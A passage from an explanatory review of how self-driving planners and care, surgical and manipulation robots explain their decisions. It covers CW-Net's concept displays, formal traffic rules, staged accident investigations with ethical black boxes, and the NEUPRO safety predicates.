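The car stops, and the display shows 90% for "close to another vehicle" and 35% for "approaching stopped vehicle". But the first concept adds 2.7 to the rewards for both stopping and driving on, so the car would also have stopped without it. It stopped because of the second concept. To explain why the car stopped instead of driving on, the display would have to compare the concept values of both candidates.

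The comparison also raises the possibility of concept leakage. Whether the car is currently close to a cyclist doesn't depend on the trajectory it will choose. If every concept described only the present scene and the classifier were perfect, all the candidate trajectories would get the same values and the same reward, so the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. The values must therefore contain some information about the trajectories, perhaps how soon each one slows down.

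Some names can express part of this information. For example, a car that turns off before reaching a stopped vehicle is no longer approaching it. But if "close to cyclist" also varies with how gently a trajectory brakes, the driver can't learn that from the name.

### Named concepts without written rules

Like a symbolic layer, CW-Net uses named concepts that people can check against the road. But it lacks a symbolic layer's explicit rules, such as one requiring the car to stop for a stopped vehicle. Instead, its reward layer learned how much weight to give each concept by imitating the original planner.

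Kenny and colleagues describe their method as a form of case-based reasoning, in which a program treats a new situation like similar ones it has seen. When the car approaches a queue, the classifier matches the scene to training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", and the reward layer favours the kind of driving that suited those scenes. The system can therefore name the type of scene it has recognised. It can't derive the decision to stop from a traffic rule, and an engineer can't add a rule about the minimum distance to a cyclist.

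The classifier was also often wrong about which concepts applied. On scenes not used in training, the 2024 version reports an average recall of 77% and an average precision of 23%. The classifier therefore found about three quarters of the cases where a concept applied, but about three quarters of its positive reports were false. Its average accuracy was 54%.

MIT News attributes accurate recognition across many settings to the large labelled dataset. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* paper still show classification errors. These errors don't make the explanations unfaithful, because the planner acts on the same values that the driver sees.

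### The parked cars and the traffic cone

Kenny and colleagues tested the system on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, a support engineer ran the software, and a researcher directed the tests. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, explains that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. This suited the tests because a driver most needs an explanation when a car does something unexpected.

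In the first case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car set off, although the zone was still there.

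This test supports the explanation, but the car used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner without affecting its decisions. The driver's experiment showed that the car's position relative to the parked cars probably mattered, but not that the concept caused the stop, because the planner would have made the same decision with the classifier switched off.

In the second case, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, even though no vehicle was ahead. The team removed the cone and repeated the run. The car stopped in the same place, and its speed and the concept's value followed almost the same course as before. After aligning the two runs in time, Kenny and colleagues calculated differences of 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for the speed, compared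 with an average of more than 200 for random events.

The stop therefore did not depend on the cone. Kenny and colleagues considered the explanation faithful because the planner had misclassified the scene as containing a stopped vehicle. The explanation was also false, because there was no such vehicle. A passenger who looked only at the display would have believed there was an obstacle, while a driver who also looked at the road could see that the planner was wrong.

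The evidence for faithfulness comes mostly from the system's design. The reward layer receives only concept values, so some combination of them must have favoured the trajectory that stopped. In the other track tests too, the car tended to slow down when "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%. But several concepts feed into the reward, so a peak in this one before a stop doesn't prove that it caused the stop. Removing the cone tested the driver's theory directly. An engineer could test the displayed explanation just as directly by keeping the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" low for every candidate trajectory, leaving the other values unchanged, and seeing whether the planner chose to drive on.

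An engineer also needs to know where the imaginary vehicle came from. The dashboard map shows the objects that perception has detected, so the error occurred in perception if the vehicle appears there and in the planner if the map is correct. Tomov describes the error as a hallucination based on past training data and writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand and resolve the problem.

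CW-Net could not show what made this empty stretch of road resemble a scene with a stopped vehicle, a limit that Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. Their earlier system, PW-Net, compared a situation with particular examples, and they suggest combining the two methods. The display could then show the training scenes that the planner rated most similar, and an engineer might notice what those scenes had in common with the place where the car stopped.

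### A cyclist missing from the planner's input

In the third case, the car drove towards a cyclist who was standing still, swaying or crossing its path. For each run, the safety driver accelerated to a speed that felt safe and then switched on self-driving, so the driver's confidence determined how fast the car approached. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, and the driver at first had no reason to doubt the planner.

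The displayed value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout, which gave the driver a reason for caution. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit them. A separate rule-based system in the car had overruled the planner and braked.

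The parts of the car therefore need separate explanations:

| Part | What it did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| perception | detected the cyclist | the detection on the map |
| planner with CW-Net | chose an unsafe trajectory | the cyclist had no suitable place in its input |
| rule-based backup | stopped the car | the planned trajectory was unsafe |

CW-Net could explain only the planner, and the car stopped in spite of the planner, so no concept on the display would have correctly explained the stop. The useful information was that a concept that should have been high was low. Reading a display this way is demanding, because the driver has to know which concepts the system includes, notice that one is missing from the reasons and conclude that something else must have stopped the car.

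The driver could draw this conclusion only because the concepts feed into the decision. In the variant from the first case, the planner might have taken the cyclist into account even though the classifier had missed them, so the same low value could have been a false alarm.

An engineer also can't tell from a low value what to repair. Kenny and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training method may have handled rare concepts badly. Their own analysis of the missing inputs points to a more basic problem. The classifier learned from the internal values of a network that they left unchanged, and that network had no proper inputs for information about cyclists. Without those inputs, more scenes with cyclists would probably have helped very little.

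The backup could have provided the missing explanation, because a rule that triggers emergency braking can record the object, its distance and the limit that the planned trajectory would have broken. For this car, the message might have been "Emergency braking overrode the planner: cyclist in the planned path". The driver would then have known immediately what the display showed only indirectly over several runs.

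### Rejecting a wrong belief

Kenny and colleagues did not compare the driver on the track with one who had no display, so the driver's growing caution might have had other causes, such as experience with the car. They therefore recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 people. A control group read a generic explanation in each situation, while the other group saw the one from CW-Net. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, incorrect beliefs, such as the belief that the car had stopped because of the cone.

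Average agreement was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 among people who had seen CW-Net's explanations. This difference of about 1.6 standard deviations is very large for a study of this kind. It shows that people understood the concepts and used them to revise their idea of why the car had acted.

But in all three situations, the driver was wrong and the display pointed towards the truth. The study did not test a correct driver with a misleading display, a situation that could be common, since most positive concept reports in the 2024 tests were false. For example, a car might brake for a real cone while the classifier also falsely reports a stopped vehicle. People who trust the display might then drop a correct belief just as readily.

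The revised study also tested prediction. The Rundown reports that in an online experiment with nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, the explanations helped participants anticipate what the car would do. Prediction is closer to what a safety driver needs, because knowing why the car just stopped is useful mainly if it helps the driver foresee the next stop.

### Turning traffic law into formulas

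The backup that saved the cyclist belongs to an older tradition of explicit driving rules. Traffic law is an obvious source of such rules, but it is written for people. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops, but a computer needs that distance in metres.

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a formula as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The minimum distance is

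d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it is still accelerating at a. The third is its stopping distance when it then brakes at b_r, and the last is the stopping distance of the front car when it brakes as hard as possible, at b_f.

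Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then, and brakes at 4. The front car can brake at 8. The minimum distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If the actual gap is 38 metres, the car has to brake, and it can give a complete reason: "The gap is 38 metres, and at these speeds it must be at least 40.4." It can also calculate that slowing to 19.5 metres per second would make 38 metres enough, if the front car's speed stayed the same. CW-Net doesn't offer this calculation, because its output, "close to another vehicle" at 90%, doesn't include a minimum safe gap.

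The formula still needs numbers that the convention doesn't contain. If the engineers assume that the front car can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the minimum falls to 32 metres, and the same gap of 38 metres is legal. The explanation is therefore only as reliable as these assumptions. The perception system also has to measure the gap, and an error of three metres would be enough to reverse the decision in the first calculation.

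Other rules depend on the order of events, which engineers can express in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". A simplified rule for overtaking might be

always (overtaking begins → the other lane stays free until overtaking ends)

Albert Rizaldi and colleagues formalised German overtaking rules in 2017. They wrote the rules using abstract statements such as "keeps a safe distance", then defined each statement in terms of position, speed and acceleration. They used Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify these definitions and to generate software that monitors whether a car obeys the rules. If a car breaks a rule, such a monitor can report which statement failed and when.

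Rules can also conflict. If a delivery van blocks a lane next to a solid line, the car must cross the line or wait indefinitely. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a company whose work later became part of Motional, proposed "rulebooks" for such cases. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority and measures how badly each trajectory violates each rule. The software compares the trajectories on the most important rule first and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

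If "avoid collisions" ranks above "do not cross a solid line", which ranks above "make progress", the car will wait behind the van. If progress ranks above the line rule, the car will cross when the road is clear. Either way, it can explain the choice by naming the highest rule on which the two trajectories differ. Ranking the rules also prevents several minor advantages from outweighing one serious danger, which CW-Net's learned weights don't rule out.

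A rulebook that ranks all the candidates explains more than a monitor that only rejects some of them, because the ranking also shows why the winner beat the others. Rules that engineers use only in training, as in the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner, explain neither why a candidate was rejected nor why the winner was chosen.

### Arbitrating between two planners

Rule-based planning can also produce good driving. In 2023 a simple planner that relied heavily on hand-written methods, such as following the centreline of the correct lane, won the nuPlan planning challenge against many learned planners. Learned planners, however, can pick up habits of human driving that nobody has managed to write down, so it makes sense to run both kinds and have another program choose between them.

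Mosaic, a system from April 2026, arbitrates between rule-based and learned planners. It cut at-fault collisions in its tests from 25 to 16 (36%). These numbers are small, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 25 collisions Mosaic avoided and how many new ones it caused in the same scenes. If it avoided nine and caused none, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.004). If it avoided 16 and caused seven, the totals are the same but the evidence is much weaker (p ≈ 0.09).

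The collision count measures safety and doesn't test any explanation. An arbiter with explicit criteria would have the same strengths and limits as a checking layer in explaining decisions, but when the arbiter rejects the learned planner's trajectory, the rule-based planner can also explain the replacement.

The share of decisions that go to each planner therefore affects how much a car can explain. A car that follows its learned planner 95% of the time can explain little of its everyday driving, though it may be able to explain most of its emergency manoeuvres. An arbiter's record would also have helped in Motional's cyclist test, since it would have shown on every run that the planner's trajectory had not been chosen.

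Companies are also interested in explicit rules. Oxford Semantic Technologies makes RDFox, a program that applies rules to a knowledge graph and can show the facts and rules behind a conclusion. It is working with Ignite on a 2026 project for self-driving vehicles. To judge the companies' claims about such a system, outsiders would need published measurements of how often the facts in the graph match actual road conditions. They would also need to know whether the rules choose the trajectory, check it or only describe it.

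### From the closed course to Las Vegas

Most of the evidence on explicit rules comes from formal proofs, recorded traffic and simulation. CW-Net steered a real car, but the track cases took place on closed ground, where the team could move a cone or repeat an approach to a cyclist. Public roads offer more variety, but testers can seldom repeat an event there with only one thing changed.

The *Nature* version adds material from public roads. Tomov writes that the team collected data with CW-Net on a private track and on roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person was driving the car manually in the Las Vegas recordings that the researchers used to study situational awareness. The analysis included 99 people who passed attention checks. The study compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, and the concepts helped people predict what the car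 would do, including during surprising events.

Speed and steering make a fairer comparison than the generic explanations in the earlier study, because they also tell people something about the car. However, a human driver caused the movements in these recordings, so the concepts can't have been the reasons for them. If people predicted those movements better, the concepts may have helped by drawing attention to relevant parts of the traffic, such as a vehicle stopped ahead. That is useful, but an ordinary object detector with a display might do the same. This effect is not evidence that passengers on public roads benefit from knowing a planner's actual reasons.

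According to The Rundown's summary of the researchers' project page, CW-Net is a proof of concept that they tested with one type of planner and a limited number of scenarios. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. The delay in interpretation was less of a problem on the track, where the driver could learn from several similar runs, than it would be on a public road, where the driver may get only one.

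It is still unknown whether CW-Net prevents crashes. Researchers could test whether it improves takeovers by exposing safety drivers with and without the display to the same dangerous situations and counting late and unnecessary interventions. If the display raised the share of timely takeovers from 80% to 90%, they would need about 200 dangerous situations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could stage that many on a track or in a simulator, but it would be reckless to wait for them on public roads.

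## Tests on care, surgical and manipulating robots

In surgery and care, the same explanation may have to reach a clinician before the robot acts, be clear to an untrained patient and, if somebody gets hurt, hold up when an investigator checks it weeks later. Researchers have tested some of these requirements with training exercises, staged accidents, photographs and videos.

### A surgical robot that plans its own moves

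Surgeons normally steer surgical robots by hand from a console, so the robot makes few decisions that need explaining. Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, gave a symbolic planner to a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of a surgical robot. They used the peg-and-ring task, a common exercise for trainee surgeons, in which the robot's two arms had to put coloured rings on pegs of the same colour. Each arm can reach only part of the board, so it sometimes has to pass a ring to the other.

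The planner uses answer set programming, as Mota and Sridharan's tabletop robot does. It takes in sensed facts about which rings and pegs each arm can reach, which ring is on which peg, whether a gripper is closed and what it is holding. Rules give the preconditions and effects of six actions, such as moving to a ring, grasping it and pulling it off a peg. Three other rules forbid the robot from grasping with a closed gripper, carrying a ring away before pulling it off its peg, or putting a ring on an occupied peg. The solver looks for the shortest plan that puts every reachable ring on its own peg.

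In one test, other rings occupied the coloured pegs. The robot had no rule for this, but the solver found that it could free a peg by moving its ring to a spare grey peg. If a surgeon asked why the robot was taking a ring to a peg of the wrong colour, the derivation would contain the whole answer, which is that the right peg is occupied and a ring can't go on an occupied peg.

The robot's perception is also unusually easy to inspect, because it doesn't use a neural network. The software groups the points in a depth camera's image by colour, separates rings from pegs and fits a ring shape to the result. This works because the rings, unlike organs, have bright, distinct colours. The experiment therefore shows what a symbolic planner can do when grounding is fairly easy, although the lighting and the small size of the objects still sometimes caused errors.

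The planner chooses each movement's goal, and a separate equation shapes its path:

τ dv/dt = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + K f(s)

Here x is the instrument's position, v its velocity, x₀ its starting point and g its goal. The first term pulls the instrument towards the goal like a spring, and the second slows it down. The value s falls from 1 towards 0 during the movement, so the last two terms fade out. The constant τ sets the speed. The function f gives the path its shape, which the robot learned from three people who each performed the task five times. Near a peg, the software adds a force that pushes the instrument away.

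An engineer can explain a bend in the path by pointing to the peg that caused it, but the rest of the path has its shape only because people moved that way.

While the robot moves, another program monitors it for failures. The program stops the movement and triggers replanning if a ring falls or disappears from view, or if the target peg becomes occupied. In the demonstrations, the robot recovered from a failed grasp and a failed transfer between its arms. As with the screw-fastening robot, a message such as "ring fallen" would report the failure but not its physical cause.

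Planning took 0.11 to 0.13 seconds in the three scenes that Ginesi and colleagues tested, and 1.78 seconds in the hardest case, where the arms had to exchange all four rings. The hardest case rose to 8.64 seconds when the solver also had to prefer the nearest ring. That delay is harmless on a training board, but a surgeon could not wait that long for a new plan if a blood vessel started to bleed.

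Ginesi and colleagues did not report a success rate. Their video shows the facts the robot treats as true at each step, but they did not test whether this helps surgeons notice a mistake or step in sooner. They also acknowledge that the task is still far from real surgery.

### Learning the rules from examples

The team in Verona wrote the rules by hand, and a person can easily forget one. Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples by searching for short rules that, together with known facts, account for the examples. In a 2021 follow-up study, Meli, Sridharan and Fiorini used it to learn rules for the ring task. In 1,000 simulated scenes, the planner performed better with the learned rules than with the handwritten ones, particularly in planning time.

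*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) shows how a robot can learn a larger set of rules in stages, since learning everything at once would make the search too large. To build a tower, for example, it might first learn which materials belong on which level, then use that rule to learn where to place the next block. The method requires people to choose the predicates beforehand and assumes that the robot can already ground them.

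A learned rule can be readable, fit every example and still be wrong. In the 15 demonstrations that Ginesi and colleagues recorded to learn movements, people always placed the rings in the order red, green, blue, yellow. A program that learned rules from these recordings could produce a rule that the red ring must come first. The robot could then explain its choice faithfully with a rule that no surgeon intended. A surgeon would probably spot the mistake if she read the rule, which is an advantage over a neural network that had learned the same pattern.

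Other researchers have used natural language where the Verona team used logic. In 2025, a group led by Johns Hopkins University presented SRT-H, a robot with two neural networks. One writes short instructions, and the other carries them out. The robot completed one phase of a gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without human help. A surgeon can read the instructions, but not a logical derivation of them. The second network also receives camera images, so the instructions may not be all that determines the movement. Researchers would have to change the instructions to measure their effect, as with the driving models that write text.

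### An accident with a care robot

A planner's derivation covers only the planner's decisions, and robots can hurt people in many other ways. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 10,624 reports to the FDA about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, in more than 1.75 million procedures. A record of the planner's reasoning would not help an investigator much if, for example, an instrument had broken.

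Winfield and colleagues use a fictional care robot to show what an investigator might need. The robot fetches drinks for an elderly woman and is supposed to call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders around, apparently aimlessly, and nobody has received a call. Her family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it didn't raise the alarm.

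The second question is about something the robot did not do, which is hard to reconstruct from a record of its movements. A symbolic layer could help if the robot stored the result of each check. Suppose the rule is to call when fallen(person) is true. If the stored results show that the predicate stayed false, the fault lies in perception. If it became true and the robot tried to call, the investigator should check the network connection. The robot's movements may have been identical in both cases.

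According to De Gasperis and colleagues, an ontology called HERON checks the tasks of healthcare robots against explicit safety rules. It has no link to camera images, so another part of the robot would have to work out whether a person had fallen.

Winfield's team proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. This device or program securely records sensor data, motor commands and the robot's control decisions so that investigators have a record. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for it.

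The team then tested it by staging accidents, as part of a research project called RoboTIPS. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot, a wheeled humanoid called Pepper, followed a fixed program. An expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the log. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, as did the investigators in a rehearsal that April.

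This is encouraging, but the investigators had both the witnesses and the log, and RoboTIPS does not report which findings depended on the log. They might have reached the same conclusion from the witnesses alone. A second investigation in June 2023 concerned a girl's robot dog whose behaviour changed after a software virus. The investigators again found the cause by combining testimony with the log. The team staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl, for ethical and practical reasons.

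### What the log settled

The project's third accident shows the log's value much more clearly, although it took place in a simulated warehouse. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents involving a worker wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms. In the first, he argues with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. The colleague says the worker pushed him, and the worker denies it. Later, the worker ignores advice to take a break and lifts boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and he says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands.

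The log stored 12 values once a second. Six came from the system that reads the wearer's muscle signals and decides when to move the elbows. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

The investigators found no arm movements in the log for the argument, which suggested that the worker might not have pushed his colleague. But they could not be confident, because a real fault had prevented the log from storing the muscle signals. The log's design probably also made a push hard to detect, since a shove can take less than a second and the worker might have pushed from the shoulder without bending his elbows much.

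They were confident that the box fell because the frame had lost power, since every value had dropped to zero. They were right, as the organisers had disconnected the power on purpose. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in the recorder could also produce a row of zeros, and recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, the testimony helped to rule out a recorder fault, since the worker had felt the frame stop responding and the paramedic could not move his arm.

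A symbolic layer would have added little here. The frame did not decide to freeze, so there was no derivation to store.

The investigators had trouble reading the log and asked for a program that could plot or replay the data. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews, to ask better questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it covers only part of what happened. A derivation might well be more persuasive than a log, because it is a finished argument.

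Staged accidents would be a good way to test this, because the organisers know the true cause. They could make a care robot fail by giving it a false predicate, then give one team of investigators the derivation and another team only the sensor data. The derivation would prove useful if the first team found the cause more often, but harmful if that team accepted the false predicate without checking it.

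### Scissors near a person

Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Most of the robot accidents happened because the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect. To help prevent such accidents, a robot that works near people could check its surroundings before it moves and explain why it is holding back.

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system that learns to recognise dangerous scenes. It works on images from REASON, a collection the team made with real robots. Experts write the safety rules, for example that a scene is unsafe if the robot holds a sharp object close to a person, and NEUPRO learns only how to ground the predicates.

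An existing neural network, Grounding DINO, first finds the objects in the image. A small network then gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1. To evaluate a rule, the software multiplies the values of its conditions, and it replaces x with 1 − x for a condition that must be false. If the robot is holding scissors with a value of 0.95 and they are close to a nurse with a value of 0.80, the result is

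0.95 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.76

The 1 is for "sharp", which comes from background knowledge about scissors and not from the image. If several people are in the scene, the software combines their results with the formula

γ log Σ exp(xᵢ/γ)

For a small γ, the combined value is close to the largest of the values. If a patient further away has a result of 0.285 and γ is 0.1, the combined value is still about 0.76.

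These numbers are convenient for training but hard to interpret as probabilities. The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, which was already doubtful for the screw-fastening robot. Because the method takes roughly the largest value, ten people at moderate risk raise the result little more than one person does, although the chance that at least one of the ten is in danger could be much higher.

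NEUPRO can learn from images that people have labelled only by whether they satisfy a rule. Each error changes the values of the predicates in that rule, so nobody has to label every predicate. But this training can produce reasoning shortcuts. If the robot's arm is stretched out in every training image of scissors near a person, the network's "close" predicate might detect the stretched-out arm instead of closeness.

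The team therefore also tested the predicates directly, and NEUPRO was more accurate overall on the eight predicates than two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-VL2. But each predicate had only five test images. Even with no errors in five independent judgments, the true error rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

The next table shows how often each method correctly classified scenes as safe or unsafe. The ordinary classifier is a neural network the team trained separately for each task, without rules. The last column gives the better score of the two vision-language models, with or without the rules in their instructions.

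| Task | NEUPRO | Ordinary classifier | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| occlusion | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| cabinet | 96% | 96% | 62% |
| near | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| object above a laptop | 100% | 98% | 78% |
| collision | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| object close to a person | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| pointing at a person | 92% | 86% | 77% |
| all tasks together | 92% | not tested | 55% |

NEUPRO clearly beat the vision-language models. Its lead over the ordinary classifier was small in most tasks, and the two tied on one. The rules are therefore more valuable for their flexibility and readability than for their accuracy. An engineer can add a safety requirement by writing another rule. Predicates that NEUPRO learned for one task also remained accurate in others.

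The value of the rules was clearest when the same position could be safe or dangerous depending on the object. For example, it is risky to hold a cup over a laptop but safe to hold a towel there. NEUPRO classified all these scenes correctly. Qwen3.5 called nearly every scene safe, so it was right about 96% of the scenes with soft objects and none of those with hard ones. With the rules in its instructions, it recognised 36% of the dangerous scenes, but its accuracy on the safe ones fell to 76%.

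In these experiments, NEUPRO judged images and did not control a robot, despite the paper's title. Because it judges each image on its own, it can't detect whether the scissors are moving towards or away from the nurse. If Grounding DINO fails to detect the nurse, NEUPRO has no facts about her, and the robot might treat the scene as safe. The surgeon would then get no warning, and the record would show no failed rule.

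Ye, Liu and colleagues illustrate the explanations with one image, in which the robot is holding scissors and is close to a person. The system lists these two facts and the rule that makes the scene unsafe. A nurse could check both facts at a glance, which is probably the best feature of the design. The team did not test whether people understand such explanations or react to them in time.

### Explaining an action through contact

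*Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* uses changes over time to identify actions, because a single image of a hand near a cup doesn't show whether the person is picking it up or putting it down. For every pair of objects, the software records whether they touch, how they are placed (for example, one inside the other) and how they move relative to each other. It adds a new entry only when one of these relations changes. When someone cuts a cucumber, the important changes are that the hand touches the knife, the two move together and the knife touches the cucumber.

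The software compares the latest entry with a list of basic actions, each with its own preconditions. An action's score is the average confidence of its preconditions, counting any that do not hold as zero:

score = (1/n) Σ (confidence of each precondition that holds)

Suppose cutting has three preconditions. Two hold with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, but the knife isn't touching the cucumber, so the third gets 0. The score is the average, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or about 0.57. If the threshold is 0.5, the software may still conclude that the person is cutting. An ordinary planner would reject the action because one precondition fails.

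This tolerance is useful when a hand blocks the camera's view, but it weakens the explanation. The explanation module selects only facts that support the chosen action, so it would mention the hand and the knife but omit that the contact was missing, the fact a reader most needs to check the conclusion.

The tests used videos of people cooking and assembling toys, not of robots. The system identified the current action in 42.5% of cases in the cooking videos and 43.0% in the assembly videos. The best neural networks in the comparison reached 44.8% and 41.1%. The system therefore misidentified more than half of the actions, and in those cases it would explain an action that wasn't happening.

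The system did better at predicting the next action, scoring 51.0% and 54.5%, compared with 39.2% and 38.5% for the best networks. Oddly, it predicts the next action more accurately than it recognises the current one, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The comparison with other systems is also unreliable. Most of the other systems' recognition scores come from earlier papers, whereas the new system sorted the cooking videos into its own set of basic actions, which may be an easier task. One network has a score of 41.1% for the cooking videos in a test with added noise, but elsewhere the paper gives this same figure for the assembly videos and no figure for the cooking videos.

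Comparisons between versions of the system are more informative. Without confidence values, its accuracy on the cooking videos fell from 42.5% to 39.1%, and without the preconditions it fell to 37.5%. The explicit reasoning therefore seems to help it recognise actions. The evidence for the explanations is weaker, because the author judged their consistency from examples. The author suggests that a robot could use the same method to choose its next action, but leaves that for future work.

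### Who judged the explanations

None of these trials took place in a clinic or involved a patient.

| Trial | Setting | What the researchers tested | Who judged the explanation or log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring transfer, Ginesi and colleagues | laboratory, surgical research robot | planning time and recovery from failures | nobody |
| care-robot accident, RoboTIPS | laboratory, staged with a real robot | whether investigators could find the robot's role | two investigators |
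| robot-dog incident, RoboTIPS | staged investigation | whether investigators could find the cause | the investigators |
| exoskeleton accident, Winfield and colleagues | laboratory, staged with a real exoskeleton | whether investigators could explain two incidents | two investigators |
| NEUPRO, Ye, Liu and colleagues | images of real robots | accuracy of predicates and safety verdicts | nobody, one example shown |
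| event chains, *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* | videos of people | recognising and predicting actions | the author, from examples |

The accident investigators are the only outside readers in the table, and the exoskeleton's log gave them measurements and control signals, not a chain of facts and rules. In the medicine-bottle study, Edmonds and colleagues showed participants a robot's symbolic steps, but the participants were watching videos and were not caring for a patient.
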